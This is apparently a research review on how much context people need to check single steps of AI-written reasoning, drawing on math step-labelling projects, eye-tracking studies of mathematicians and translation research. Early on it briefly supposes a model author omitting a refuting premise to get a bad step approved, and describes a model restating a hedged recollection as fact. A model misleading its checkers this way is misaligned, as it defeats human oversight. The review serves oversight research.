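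On 13 long pieces of model reasoning, the tool caught 80% of the wrong sentences on average, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. GPT-5 with a simple prompt caught 66%, and 43% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. Chen and colleagues preferred to catch more errors and have people sort out the false alarms.

To find each step's premises, the extracting model reads every earlier statement. Over a 100-step solution, that adds up to 4,950 statements, counting repeats, while checking the steps at one and a half premises each means reading about 150. A person who found the premises themselves would save no reading, so the savings depend on trusting a model's list.

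The author can list the premises instead. Zhang and colleagues had models write each step in a fixed order, with the justification first, then the premises it uses, then the conclusion. This removes the need to search for the premises, but an author who wanted to get a bad step approved could leave out the line that refutes it, much as dishonest consultants left out the telling quote in Michael and colleagues' experiment.

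### People who used a map of the premises

Chen and colleagues also studied how people cope with long reasoning. They first asked nine experienced users of AI models to find the errors in a sample of model reasoning. Four said they could not trace premises to conclusions, especially where the model had corrected itself or changed direction. Several complained about the length.

The researchers then tested their tool, ReasonDiag, with 16 people recruited at a university. ReasonDiag draws the steps as circles, connects premises to conclusions with lines, and marks suspected errors and everything that depends on them in red. Each participant examined a calculation and a question about baseball statistics. One mathematics student started from the final answer of the 97-step calculation, followed the red lines back, and found the forgotten borrow by comparing the suspect step with its premises.

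Participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps and 5.81 for the clarity of the links between premises and conclusions. Everyone used the tool, with no plain-text comparison, so these ratings cannot show whether it helped people judge steps more accurately or with less context. Participants could also open the full reasoning at any time.

One participant said that working out why a step was wrong still took a "fair amount of reasoning" after the tool had displayed it. Another could not tell which steps the lines connected when many of them crossed. Lines cross like this when many later steps use the same statement, which Zhang and colleagues found to be more common in harder problems. A map of the whole argument may therefore become harder to read as problems get harder, even if each step still has only one or two premises.

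In the baseball question, the model first recalled a player's statistics with phrases such as "but I'm not sure", then later repeated them as fact without any new evidence and based its answer on them. A checker who receives only the confident repetition as a premise has no reason to doubt it. Only someone who checks the step where the model repeated the statistics can see that it dropped the hedge.

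## What people who label mathematical steps are shown

Steps in mathematical solutions seem to have few premises, but the teams that pay people to find errors in them have shown these checkers far more than the premises. None of these teams compared human checkers given different amounts of context, so their choices show only what they thought checkers needed.

### Grade-school problems with a worked solution

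The earliest of these projects, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), used the easiest problems, which were grade-school ones from GSM8K. Annotators saw each problem with a model's solution and a correct worked solution. They looked for the first major mistake, meaning a step that states something incorrect or that someone would have to undo to reach the right solution. Judging whether a step needs undoing requires some idea of how the solution could continue, which the premises don't provide.

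The researchers then labelled every step before the mistake correct, and the mistake and every step after it incorrect. Annotators made only one decision per solution, but this produced 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions. A "correct" label therefore means that the step and all those before it are right.

Even with this much context, the annotators often disagreed. The researchers had two people label 20% of the solutions. They then removed problems that annotators had called ambiguous and the work of annotators who often disagreed with others, which together made up about a fifth of the data.

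Two people also checked solutions with the right final answer from ten models. For one model, both found a mistake in 4.8% of the solutions, and at least one did in 18.0%, so they agreed on about 87%. If they had each flagged solutions at random at their average rate of 11.4%, they would have agreed on about 80%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level of chance and 1 when agreement is perfect, is about 0.35. For the model with the fewest errors, at least one person flagged 6.8% of the solutions, but they never flagged the same one.

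Mistakes in solutions with right answers are often small, and people can disagree about whether they count as mistakes. One problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. A model correctly found that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled six to get 12. Uesato and colleagues count this as an error. A more forgiving reader might call it clumsy wording, and more context would not settle the disagreement.

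### Competition problems with only the final answer

Lightman and colleagues used harder problems but gave their labellers less information. The labellers saw the problem, the model's steps and the correct final answer. The researchers included the answer to help labellers notice their own misunderstandings, but left out worked solutions because these might bias labellers towards one method.

Labellers gave each step one of three ratings:

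- A neutral step is correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and contains only computations that people can verify easily.
- A positive step meets the same conditions and also makes progress towards the solution.
- Every other step is negative.

Under these instructions, a correct step counts as negative if its computations are hard to verify. The rule discourages large steps, so it also limits how much reasoning a labeller has to do at once. But nobody can tell whether a step is appropriate in context, or makes progress, from the step alone. (Elsewhere in the paper, the neutral rating is for ambiguous steps, such as a valid but poor suggestion, so that the researchers could decide later whether to count them as correct.)

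In one released record, the problem is to find the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. The model's first two steps give the goal and a plan to factor both numbers, and the labeller rated them neutral. The third step gives 200,000 as 2⁵ × 10⁴, which equals 320,000, so the labeller rated it negative and did not go on to the other 13 steps. The labeller didn't need the earlier steps to find this mistake. Most of the remaining steps are correct statements about 20!, but the last gives the answer as 320,000, which can't be a factor of 200,000 because it is larger. The whole task took about four and a half minutes, including ratings for four alternative versions of the third step.

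#### Why labelling stopped at the first error

Lightman and colleagues gave two reasons for having labelers stop at the first error. The first was to keep the comparison with outcome supervision simple. Both methods show whether a solution contains a mistake, and when labeling stops at the first one, step labels add only its location. The second was to keep the amount of labeling work similar for both methods, because without an easily checked answer, deciding whether a solution is correct takes as much work as finding its first mistake.

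The rule also simplifies the labeller's job, because a labeller who reaches step 9 has already approved steps 1 to 8 and can use them as premises.

The final answer was also a strong hint. In the main phase of the project, only 13.2% of the solutions reached the correct answer, because the researchers deliberately chose convincing wrong ones. For most solutions, labellers could therefore tell there was a mistake before they began looking for it.

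#### Quality control

Before the main phase, every labeller rated 30 test solutions, and the researchers admitted those whose labels matched the researchers' own at least 75% of the time. They then mixed 10 to 20 more test problems into each of ten rounds of work. They dropped labellers whose quality fell too far and wrote teaching material about common mistakes.

The 75% threshold shows only how much disagreement the researchers would tolerate. They published no rate of agreement between labellers, but someone could calculate one because the released data identify the test solutions and the (anonymous) labellers. About 800,000 of the roughly 1.09 million labels remained after the researchers removed the quality-control labels and those from tasks that labellers could not complete.

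### Reference solutions for harder problems

For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) hired people with doctoral-level mathematical expertise to find the first error in 3,400 model-written solutions. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The annotators had all passed an exam and taken a tutorial. Although they only had to find errors, they hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, which made them slower and less accurate. The researchers therefore gave them reference solutions but told them to keep checking the model's work step by step.

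This is the clearest case of designers adding context because annotators struggled without it. The researchers did not publish how well annotators agreed before and after the change.

Three people first labelled each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and, if needed, a fifth person labelled it until three gave the same answer. The researchers discarded solutions on which no three people agreed. The table shows how often the first three all agreed, which for a flawed solution means they chose the same step.

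| Problems | Average steps (flawed solutions) | First three agreed, flawed solutions | First three agreed, correct solutions | Right-answer solutions with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.3 | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| MATH | 6.8 | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 8.9 | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 8.6 | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

These figures overstate agreement because they leave out the discarded solutions, about 30% of the total. If those count as disagreements, the first three annotators agreed on only about 46% of all the solutions they labelled.

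Agreement fell with each increase in difficulty, partly because longer solutions have more steps where annotators can see an error. But length alone can't explain the drop, because correct solutions were only about 45% longer on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K. If each annotator has the same small, independent chance of wrongly flagging any step of a correct solution, the agreement figures imply that this chance is about 0.3% on GSM8K and 1.0% on Omni-MATH.

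The last column suggests another reason why labellers need more material for harder problems. Only 3.5% of GSM8K solutions with a right final answer contained an error in their steps, so a right answer is good evidence that the steps are right too. On Omni-MATH, more than half of the solutions with a right answer contained an error. The final answer, which was all that Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers, is therefore much less useful for judging the steps of hard problems.

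#### Olympiad proofs, graded step by step

Many olympiad problems ask for a proof and have no final answer to check. Such open-ended problems account for 78.5% of the solutions in Hard2Verify, compared with about 10% of ProcessBench. Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify by having GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve 80 problems from ten recent competitions, which produced 200 solutions with 1,860 steps.

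Most of the annotators had advanced graduate training in mathematics. They received the official solutions and detailed instructions, which the researchers revised during a pilot. After the first annotation, each solution went through three rounds of human review. The work took over 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step.

Pandit and colleagues required each step to be both valid and adequately justified. Under their strict rule, labelers also mark a valid step as wrong if it relies on an earlier mistake, so they can't label a step just by confirming that it follows from its premises.

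An annotator who reads from the top can use the verdicts on earlier steps to judge later ones, so the rule does not necessarily make every step harder to check. However, the labels do not show how many steps were wrong in themselves. The annotators marked 780 steps incorrect in at most 200 flawed solutions, an average of at least 3.9 each, and many of these steps were probably valid inferences from earlier mistakes.

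*MR-GSM8K* (2023), an earlier benchmark of grade-school problems, also gave annotators worked solutions, but its manual warned that some reach the right answer by incorrect reasoning. An annotator who trusts such a solution may reject a correct step because it differs from a flawed step in the solution.

### Grading whole proofs

Some later projects have people grade whole proofs. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had five experts with experience of high-level competitions score 435 model-written proofs from 0 to 7. The experts had reference solutions and, for each problem, a marking scheme that listed what a proof must establish and how many points each part was worth.

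The marking scheme for one problem about the roots of a polynomial gives one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and two for showing that two related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position. It gives two more for deducing that a third polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row, and the last two for proving that this rules out distinct real roots. It also lists point deductions and remarks that earn no points. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes, and the experts judged about 85% of them reasonable and of high quality. The researchers told the experts to give full credit for valid proofs that used a different approach.

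For the 41% of proofs that more than one expert scored, the scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) reported similar agreement on 48 solutions to 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad problems. They had planted errors in the solutions to match deductions in the marking schemes. Two annotators gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. An annotator can lose track of exactly where an argument failed and still give it the right score, so this agreement is weak evidence of how well people judge individual steps.

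#### Fatal and recoverable errors

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, collected 888 model-written proofs of university problems, some from doctoral qualifying exams. They had annotators with PhD-level training read each proof to the end rather than follow the practice of stopping at the first error, because that error may be a trivial slip and a later one may ruin the proof. The annotators separated fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones, which a small correction or added justification can fix.

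The proof that √2 is irrational shows the difference between a repairable error and a fatal one. If line 5 has q² = 2k instead of q² = 2k², the line is wrong. But line 6 depends only on q² being even, which is still true, so a reader can correct the slip and the proof stands. In the version of the proof for √4, the false claim that p must be divisible by 4 can't be repaired, because √4 is a whole number.

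An annotator can confirm that q² = 2k is a mistake by looking at lines 2 and 4. To decide whether the mistake is fatal, the annotator must also know how later lines use the equation, but that is a separate question from whether the step is valid. The experts also verified or revised the reference solutions.

#### Agreeing that a proof is wrong, but not where

*Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed figures on agreement. The researchers sampled 600 model-written solutions to problems from university textbooks, 100 in each of six subjects. The annotators had mathematics PhDs or comparable qualifications. They saw the problem, a reference solution and the numbered steps of the model's solution, and the researchers told them not to reject a solution for harmless notation or style issues.

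Two people independently judged 180 of the solutions. They agreed on whether to accept a solution 89.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. When both rejected it, they named the same first wrong step only 52.8% of the time, though they were within one step of each other 76.9% of the time.

Fang and colleagues' annotators agreed far more about university mathematics, as measured by kappa, than Uesato and colleagues' annotators did about grade-school problems. This does not mean that university proofs are easier to check. Uesato's annotators saw only solutions with right answers, where mistakes were rare and often minor. Fang's annotators saw a mixture of solutions, about half of which people accepted, and had clear instructions about minor flaws.

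They also published error rates by subject, but for their automatic verifier, not for people. They measured its errors against human judgements. The verifier reviews each solution eight times and accepts it only if no review finds an error.

| Subject | Solutions people accepted | Verifier's acceptances that people rejected | Verifier's rejections that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract algebra | 42.1% | 9.8% | 19.3% |
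| Differential geometry | 37.8% | 11.4% | 20.7% |
| Discrete mathematics | 52.3% | 7.2% | 16.9% |
| Mathematical analysis | 54.6% | 6.8% | 15.8% |
| Probability | 55.4% | 7.9% | 17.5% |
| Topology | 45.2% | 9.1% | 18.6% |

The verifier did worst in differential geometry, where people accepted the fewest solutions, and best in analysis. The margins of error overlap, so this ranking could be due to chance. It also can't show in which subjects people disagree with each other most often. The annotators received the same kinds of material for all six subjects, so the ranking can't show whether they would need more context in some than in others.

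### Comparing the projects

In the table, "context" means what checkers received besides the problem and the model's solution. If a project's labels came from a review process, the last column describes that process.

| Project | Problems | Context | Checkers | Agreement or review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, 2022 | Grade school | Worked solution | Recruited annotators | Two people agreed on whether 76–94% of right-answer solutions had a mistake, depending on the model |
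| Lightman and colleagues, 2023 | Competition | Final answer | Labellers who passed a test | At least 75% match with the researchers' labels to be admitted |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2024 | Grade school to olympiad | Reference solution and answer | Doctoral-level experts | First three agreed on 81% (easiest) to 56% (hardest) of the solutions kept |
| Pandit and colleagues, 2025 | Olympiad | Official solution | Mostly graduate-level mathematicians | Three rounds of review |
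| Ma and colleagues, 2025 | Olympiad and university competitions | Reference solution and marking scheme | Five experts with competition experience | 87.5% within one point out of seven |
| Kong and colleagues, 2026 | University to doctoral exams | Reference solution that experts checked | PhD-level experts | Expert review of the whole proof |
| Fang and colleagues, 2026 | University textbooks | Reference solution | PhDs or similar | 89% on accepting or rejecting, 53% on the first wrong step |
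| Ospanov and colleagues, 2026 | Olympiad | Reference solution and marking scheme | Two annotators | 85% within one point out of seven |

From 2023 onwards, designers generally gave annotators more material as problems got harder, moving from final answers to reference solutions and sometimes marking schemes. The earliest work doesn't fit this pattern, because annotators with the easiest problems had full worked solutions and those with harder competition problems did not.

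Several other things changed along with difficulty. The solutions came from stronger models, whose mistakes are probably subtler. Annotators went from finding the first mistake to grading every step or judging the whole proof. Budgets also differed, since Lightman and colleagues needed labels for about 75,000 solutions and Pandit and colleagues for only 200. A team that spends two and a half hours on each solution has good reason to show annotators the competition's published solution, whether or not they need it.

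The amount of context increased even though the checkers also became more expert. Experts have more background knowledge, so they should need less material to judge the same step. The hesitation of doctoral-level annotators in ProcessBench therefore suggests that the harder problems required more context, at least for people working at a reasonable speed.

ProcessBench is also the best of these projects for isolating difficulty, because people with the same level of expertise followed the same rules and had reference solutions for all four sets of problems. Agreement still fell from 81% to 56%. The annotators may have needed more context for the harder problems, or they may have had the relevant facts but found the reasoning too difficult. The figures don't show which explanation is right, because there was no second group that saw more or less material.

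None of the projects asked people to judge a step from its premises alone. Two earlier lines might have been enough for many steps, so the table can't show that people needed a reference solution or how fast the required context grows.

The 52.8% agreement between the two annotators in the study by Fang and colleagues gives some idea of how reliable people are with plenty of context. If each annotator had the same independent chance of finding the true first error, and they never chose the same wrong step, each would have been right about 73% of the time. If the target were 90%, even the whole solution and a reference would not be enough context for this task.

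Judging one given step is easier than finding the first error. If one annotator says the first error is in step 5 and the other says step 6, they still agree about steps 1 to 4. Annotators' reliability on single steps is therefore probably well above 73%.

A reference solution is also unavailable when an AI system proves something new. Even when one exists, it can leave out a lot. Fang and colleagues had AI models look for missing reasoning in about 206,000 textbook proofs, then write out and prove the missing pieces. After quality checks, they kept about 174,000 of these. A checker who has the textbook proof would still need enough background knowledge to fill such gaps.

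### Model graders with more and less context

Ma and colleagues did vary context within one project, but their graders were AI models. Each model scored the same proofs with a reference solution, a marking scheme, both, or neither. The table gives the average difference from the experts' scores, in points out of seven.

| Model | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
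| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

Without either document, every model gave scores that were too high, by an average of 0.9 points for o3 and 2.6 for GPT-4o. Ought's judges similarly tended to believe claims when they had seen little of the evidence.

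The marking scheme helped every model more than the reference solution did. For five of the six models, adding the reference solution to the scheme made the scores slightly worse, although most of these differences are within the margin of error. A short list of what a proof must establish seems to be more useful to these models than a complete proof.

However, the experts had used the same schemes to produce the scores. A model given the scheme has the point value of each part, so it can match the experts more closely without getting better at finding errors. The reference solutions contain no point values, which makes their effect easier to interpret. They reduced the average difference for all six models, though the reductions for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were within the margin of error. These averages combine problems from all six competitions, so they don't show whether the reference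 solutions helped more with harder problems.

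## How mathematicians check a line of a proof

People who label mathematical steps see only the context that the project's organisers give them, whereas a mathematician reading a complete proof can look at any part of it. Recording where mathematicians look is therefore one way to find out how much context they choose to use.

### Eye movements between lines

*Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012) tracked the eyes of 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year mathematics students at Loughborough University in England. Each person read six short arguments on a screen, with no time limit, and judged whether each was a valid proof. Four were students' attempts to prove that if n² is divisible by 3, then n is too, taken from *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts* (Selden and Selden). The other two concerned the integral of 1/x and prime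 numbers of the form 4k + 1.

The arguments average about seven lines, so reading one straight through would take only about seven eye movements between lines. The mathematicians made an average of 78.8 of these movements per argument, and the students made 53.3. Most of the mathematicians' extra movements were between neighbouring lines, and the groups did not differ significantly in jumps of two or more lines.

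Inglis and Alcock suspected that the mathematicians were looking for warrants, the unstated reasons why one line follows from others. (In the √2 proof, the warrant for line 3 is that a number whose square is even must be even.) They tested this on the argument about primes paraphrased in the table. The premises in the last column come from the argument's logic, not from the experiment.

| Line | Statement | Premises |
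|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suppose only finitely many primes have the form 4k + 1 | none (an assumption) |
| 2 | List them as p₁, p₂, …, pₙ | 1 |
| 3 | Let a = p₁p₂…pₙ + 4 | 2 |
| 4 | Dividing a by 4 leaves remainder 1 | 2, 3 |
| 5 | Every number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also does | none |
| 6 | Each prime in the list divides p₁p₂…pₙ but not 4 | 2 |
| 7 | So no prime in the list divides a | 3, 6 |
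| 8 | So a leaves remainder 1, but no prime that leaves remainder 1 divides it | 2, 4, 7 |
| 9 | Contradiction | 5, 8 |

Line 5 is false. The number 9 leaves remainder 1, but its only prime factor is 3, which leaves remainder 3.

The researchers counted how often a reader's eyes went from a line to the one before it and back again. Mathematicians did this 14.9 more times for pairs of lines that needed a warrant than for pairs that did not, and students did it 5.0 more times. However, six pairs needed a warrant and only two did not. If the counts are totals rather than averages per pair, as they appear to be, a mathematician who looked back 3.7 times at every pair would show about the same difference. The result fits the idea that mathematicians search for warrants, but it could also mean that they look back more often than students in general.

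### Why a look back does not measure required context

An eye tracker records where people look, but not why they look there. Inglis and Alcock acknowledge this limit, and the argument about primes shows how eye-tracking data can mislead in both directions.

A reader can reject line 5 without any earlier line, because the number 9 is enough. Looking back at line 4 therefore uses context that the step doesn't require. Line 8 relies on line 4 and on the list in line 2, yet readers seldom made long jumps. Only three kinds of jump between non-neighbouring lines occurred more than once per reader on average. Readers who checked line 8 properly must have remembered most of what they needed, and an eye tracker can't count remembered lines.

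The verdicts give clearer evidence about background knowledge. Three of the six arguments contained clear mistakes. The mathematicians rejected these in all 36 judgments, while the students rejected them in 26 of 54, or 48%, which is no better than guessing. Both groups could see the whole argument, so the students did not fail for lack of context. They may have known less or used their knowledge less well. The two groups spent about the same time looking at formulas, but the mathematicians spent longer on the words, which express most of the logical connections.

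### Does a checker need the overall structure?

If experts have to understand a whole proof before they can judge any line of it, people are unlikely to be able to verify a step shown on its own. In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) asked eight mathematicians to think aloud while they judged up to eight arguments about number theory, including four about n². Seven of them began by working out what kind of proof each argument was, mainly from its assumptions, and then checked it line by line. For example, when an argument began by assuming that n² was odd, one mathematician looked ahead to make sure it also dealt with the even case.

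This first look at the structure exposed a mistake that is hard to see from a single step. One of the arguments about n² begins:

- Let n be a positive integer such that n² is a multiple of 3.
- Then n = 3m, where m is a positive integer.

The second line is true whenever the first is, so a checker who saw only these two lines could reasonably approve the step. But the argument is circular, because "n is a multiple of 3" is what it is supposed to prove. All eight of Weber's mathematicians and all 12 of Inglis and Alcock's rejected it, while 11 of the 18 students accepted it. A checker therefore needs to know the theorem as well as the step's premises. The theorem adds little to the required context because it fits in one sentence.

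Some of Weber's mathematicians said they did much more than this, reading the whole proof quickly for the general idea before going back to the details. Inglis and Alcock found no sign of this skimming. Readers who skimmed first would see the last line early, but mathematicians first looked at it after 50% of their reading time on average, and students after 66%.

Weber and his colleague Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos objected that these averages hid differences between individual readings. They argued that an early look at the last line was evidence of skimming. Inglis and Alcock replied in *Skimming* (2013) that a blink or head movement can produce a stray measurement. One mathematician's gaze apparently landed on the last line after 0.6% of the reading time, but did not return there until 51%. For the argument about the integral, Inglis and Alcock put the fastest complete first reading at around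 30% of the total time, which seems slow for a skim.

In *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, Inglis and Alcock (2018) repeated their skimming test with research papers, because short arguments might not need skimming. Ten mathematicians each chose a paper in their own field that they had been planning to read. The papers were 4 to 53 pages long, and the mathematicians read for 17 to 65 minutes. The researchers counted a reading as a skim if the person's attention reached the last third of the paper in the first third of the time. Nobody skimmed by this measure, although 92% of mathematicians in an earlier survey had said they often skim a proof first.

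The survey and the recordings may not conflict, because mathematicians may use "skim" to mean a slower kind of reading. Inglis and Alcock suggest that even the hour-long readings might count as skimming. These participants were told to read for understanding and the earlier ones to judge validity, but that difference probably doesn't explain the result, because people's eyes seem to move in much the same way for both purposes.

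The evidence so far suggests that experts want to know what a proof is meant to show and what kind of proof it is, but it doesn't show that they need an overview of every part. This is encouraging for single-step checking, at least for short proofs. Proofs in research papers usually depend on new definitions and techniques from earlier pages, so people can't normally read them in isolation. One of the ten mathematicians picked a paper in his own field but did not understand its introduction and made little progress beyond the first few pages.

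### How mathematicians settle a doubtful line

Weber's recordings include 225 occasions when a mathematician read a line whose validity could reasonably be questioned. On 122 of them, the mathematician accepted the line at once without comment. On another 77, they had doubts and then found a reason to accept it. They rejected the line on 20 occasions, and on the other six they could not decide whether to accept it.

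In 15 of those 77 cases, the mathematician worked out a short proof of the line. For instance, one line was the claim that no perfect square leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. One mathematician wrote an odd number as 2k + 1, squared it to get 4(k² + k) + 1, and saw that the remainder was always 1. An even square leaves remainder 0, so no square leaves 3.

In 33 cases, an informal reason was enough. In 19, the mathematician relied on examples, and the other ten cases did not fit any category. To check the same line about squares, another mathematician squared 5, 6, 7 and 8 and got remainders of 1, 0, 1 and 0. He also tried 24, then accepted the line. Both mathematicians settled their doubt with their own knowledge of numbers, without needing more of the proof.

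Examples can mislead a checker. In two cases, a mathematician accepted a general claim after trying a single number. One claim was that 3 raised to any even power, plus 1, leaves remainder 2 when divided by 8, and the mathematician calculated only 3² + 1 = 10. The claim is true, but someone using the same method could easily have accepted the false line about primes, which holds for 5, 13 and 17. Weber suggests that the mathematicians may have wanted only a high degree of confidence in each line. That may be enough for one reader of a short proof, but not for an argument with thousands of steps.

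Some mathematicians also ignored context they had. One tested a formula for the sum of a number's divisors on 8, although the proof had assumed that the number leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The test was still valid because the formula works for any number that is not a perfect square, so the step required less context than the proof supplied.

How mathematicians check a proof also depends on how well they know the field. A mathematician who worked in analysis told Weber that he could trust his intuition there, but had to go through number theory one logical step at a time. Another said that if he got stuck on a published proof in an unfamiliar field, he would probably just believe it. In *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (2011), Weber and Mejía-Ramos list three strategies: relying on other mathematicians who have read the proof, reading it line by line, and reading it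 in larger modules.

Six of Weber's eight mathematicians also said they would check a student's proof differently from a colleague's. Four were more inclined to assume that a strange line was wrong if a student had written it, and would work harder to justify it if a colleague had. This could be a problem when people check the work of an AI system they trust, because they may supply a valid reason for a line that the system reached through faulty reasoning.

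### Experts who disagree about short proofs

Selden and Selden claimed that mathematicians almost always agree on whether a proof is valid. The table shows how many people accepted each argument.

| Argument | Mathematicians, Inglis and Alcock | Mathematicians, Weber | Students, Inglis and Alcock |
|---|---|---|---|
| n² and 3, separate cases for odd and even squares | 0 of 12 | 0 of 8 | 9 of 18 |
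| n² and 3, by contradiction | 7 of 12 | 7 of 8 | 11 of 18 |
| n² and 3, from n × n = 3x | 5 of 12 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 18 |
| n² and 3, circular | 0 of 12 | 0 of 8 | 11 of 18 |
| Integral of 1/x | 6 of 12 | not used | 11 of 18 |
| Primes of the form 4k + 1 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 18 |

The mathematicians all agreed about the three arguments with clear mistakes but disagreed about the other three, even though each of those is less than a page long and everyone had read all of it.

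The student's argument goes straight from n × n = 3x to the conclusion that 3 divides n. This follows from a standard theorem that if a prime number divides a product, it divides at least one of the factors. All eight of Weber's mathematicians noticed that the theorem would fill the gap, but they didn't know whether the student was allowed to use it. One reasoned that the exercise would be pointless if the class had already covered the theorem, and so rejected the argument. Another declined to give a verdict without knowing what the student had learned. Rereading the proof could not have helped them, but one extra sentence about whether the student could use the theorem might have settled the matter.

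One mathematician pointed out that the argument about the integral did not define the logarithm or the exponential function, and that textbooks often define the logarithm as this integral. She expected the argument to work but could not tell what it assumed.

In 2013 Inglis, Mejía-Ramos, Weber and Alcock reported on a larger group of 109 mathematicians who judged the same argument about the integral. They also disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Most of those who had accepted it did not change their minds after reading an objection that other mathematicians had raised. This suggests that they disagreed because they had different standards for what a proof may leave out, rather than because some had missed a problem that others saw.

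Experts agree more often about conventional proofs. In *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians reached a strong consensus on the typical proofs but disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, which they considered atypical.

When experts split evenly on whether a step is valid, the context required to verify it has no clear value. Only half of them will agree with whichever verdict the experimenter calls correct, so they can't reach a target reliability of 90%. The experimenter has to decide beforehand which facts a step may use without proof and tell the checkers, and that rule then counts as part of their context.

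### Terse and explicit proofs

Authors can also change how much a checker has to read and how much the checker has to work out. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) measured these two burdens separately, using AI-written solutions to 382 competition problems.

To measure conciseness, they asked a language model to shorten each solution as much as possible without changing its logic, then divided the original word count by the new one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions were on average about 3.5 times as long as the shortened versions. To measure what they call cognitive simplicity, they had another model compare pairs of correct solutions and choose the one that was easier to follow, considering how advanced the techniques were and how many non-obvious connections the reader had to make.

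The theorem about n² shows why the two measures can conflict. A terse proof might read: "The square of a number that is not divisible by 3 leaves remainder 1, so if 3 divides n², it divides n." This is short, but it hides two cases. The explicit proof writes them out:

- (3k + 1)² = 3(3k² + 2k) + 1
- (3k + 2)² = 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1

Someone who knows the fact about remainders can approve the terse version in seconds. A reader who doesn't know it has to think of both cases and do the algebra, and may miss a case. The explicit version takes longer to read, but each step requires only school algebra.

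Petrov and colleagues point out that an expert may prefer the most compressed argument, while a novice benefits from extra detail. A fixed level of detail therefore gives some checkers too much and others too little. Lamport's structured proofs avoid this by letting each reader read the details of only the steps they doubt.

### Corollary 3.12

Experts can also disagree about a step after years of work. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a number theorist at Kyoto University, released four papers, totaling more than 500 pages, that he said proved the abc conjecture. The conjecture concerns the prime factors of whole numbers a, b and c for which a + b = c. Most of the dispute is over one step, Corollary 3.12 in the third paper.

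In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, who work in related areas, spent several days in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki. They concluded that the step had a gap that no small change could repair. Mochizuki's argument uses many copies of the same mathematical objects and compares quantities across them. Scholze and Stix argued that the inequality he needs no longer follows once someone writes down consistently how the copies correspond. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory around the step and treated copies as identical when the theory has to keep them apart. A Kyoto journal published the papers in 2021, but the dispute continued.

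A checker could hardly judge Corollary 3.12 from a card with two or three premises. They would have to know what the copies are, and when Mochizuki's theory allows treating them as the same, even to state the disagreement precisely. The specialists knew far more background than most checkers, and they still had to study much of the theory before they could argue about the step.

The amount of context needed to check the step may differ from the amount they used. If Scholze and Stix are right, a good short account of how the copies correspond might be enough to show that the step fails, but if Mochizuki is right, a checker may need to understand hundreds of pages to see that it holds. A complete proof in Lean would remove the need for people to check the inference, but they would still have to agree that its definitions matched Mochizuki's.

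The case is also famous because it is so unusual. Mathematicians publish many difficult proofs without years of public argument over one corollary, and a single extreme example can't show how many steps are like it. It also can't show how much of the trouble in checking this step came from its difficulty and how much came from other things, such as the unfamiliar terminology, the length of the papers and the way Mochizuki chose to write them.

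## How required context could be measured directly

Nobody seems to have varied the context given to people who check reasoning steps, but researchers have run similar experiments on translations, online comments, encyclopedia sentences and computer code.

### Translating a sentence without the rest of the text

Nobody can reliably translate "I put it in my car" into a language with grammatical gender without knowing what "it" is. If the previous sentence is "What did you do with the suitcase?", one sentence of context is enough. "Yes, she did" requires two. The previous sentence, "Did she give you any?", supplies the missing verb but not what "any" refers to. The sentence before that, "So you went to your wife for money", shows that "any" means money.

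*On Context Span Needed for Machine Translation Evaluation* (Castilho, Popović and Way, 2020) uses these examples to introduce a survey of speakers of 18 languages. The survey asked whether people could confidently translate 300 isolated sentences from user reviews, subtitles and *Alice in Wonderland*. For 107 sentences, more than 40% of respondents said no. (The paper's counts for the three kinds of text add up to only 97.) The researchers dropped 12 of these sentences and showed the other 95 with the two preceding sentences. For 22 of those (23%), more than 40% of respondents still said no.

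The reasons also changed. Gender accounted for 21% of the problems with isolated sentences but only 7% with the last 22, where the main problems were terminology, unfamiliar words and badly written originals. More surrounding text does little to help a reader who doesn't know a word, so some of the remaining problems came from a lack of background knowledge.

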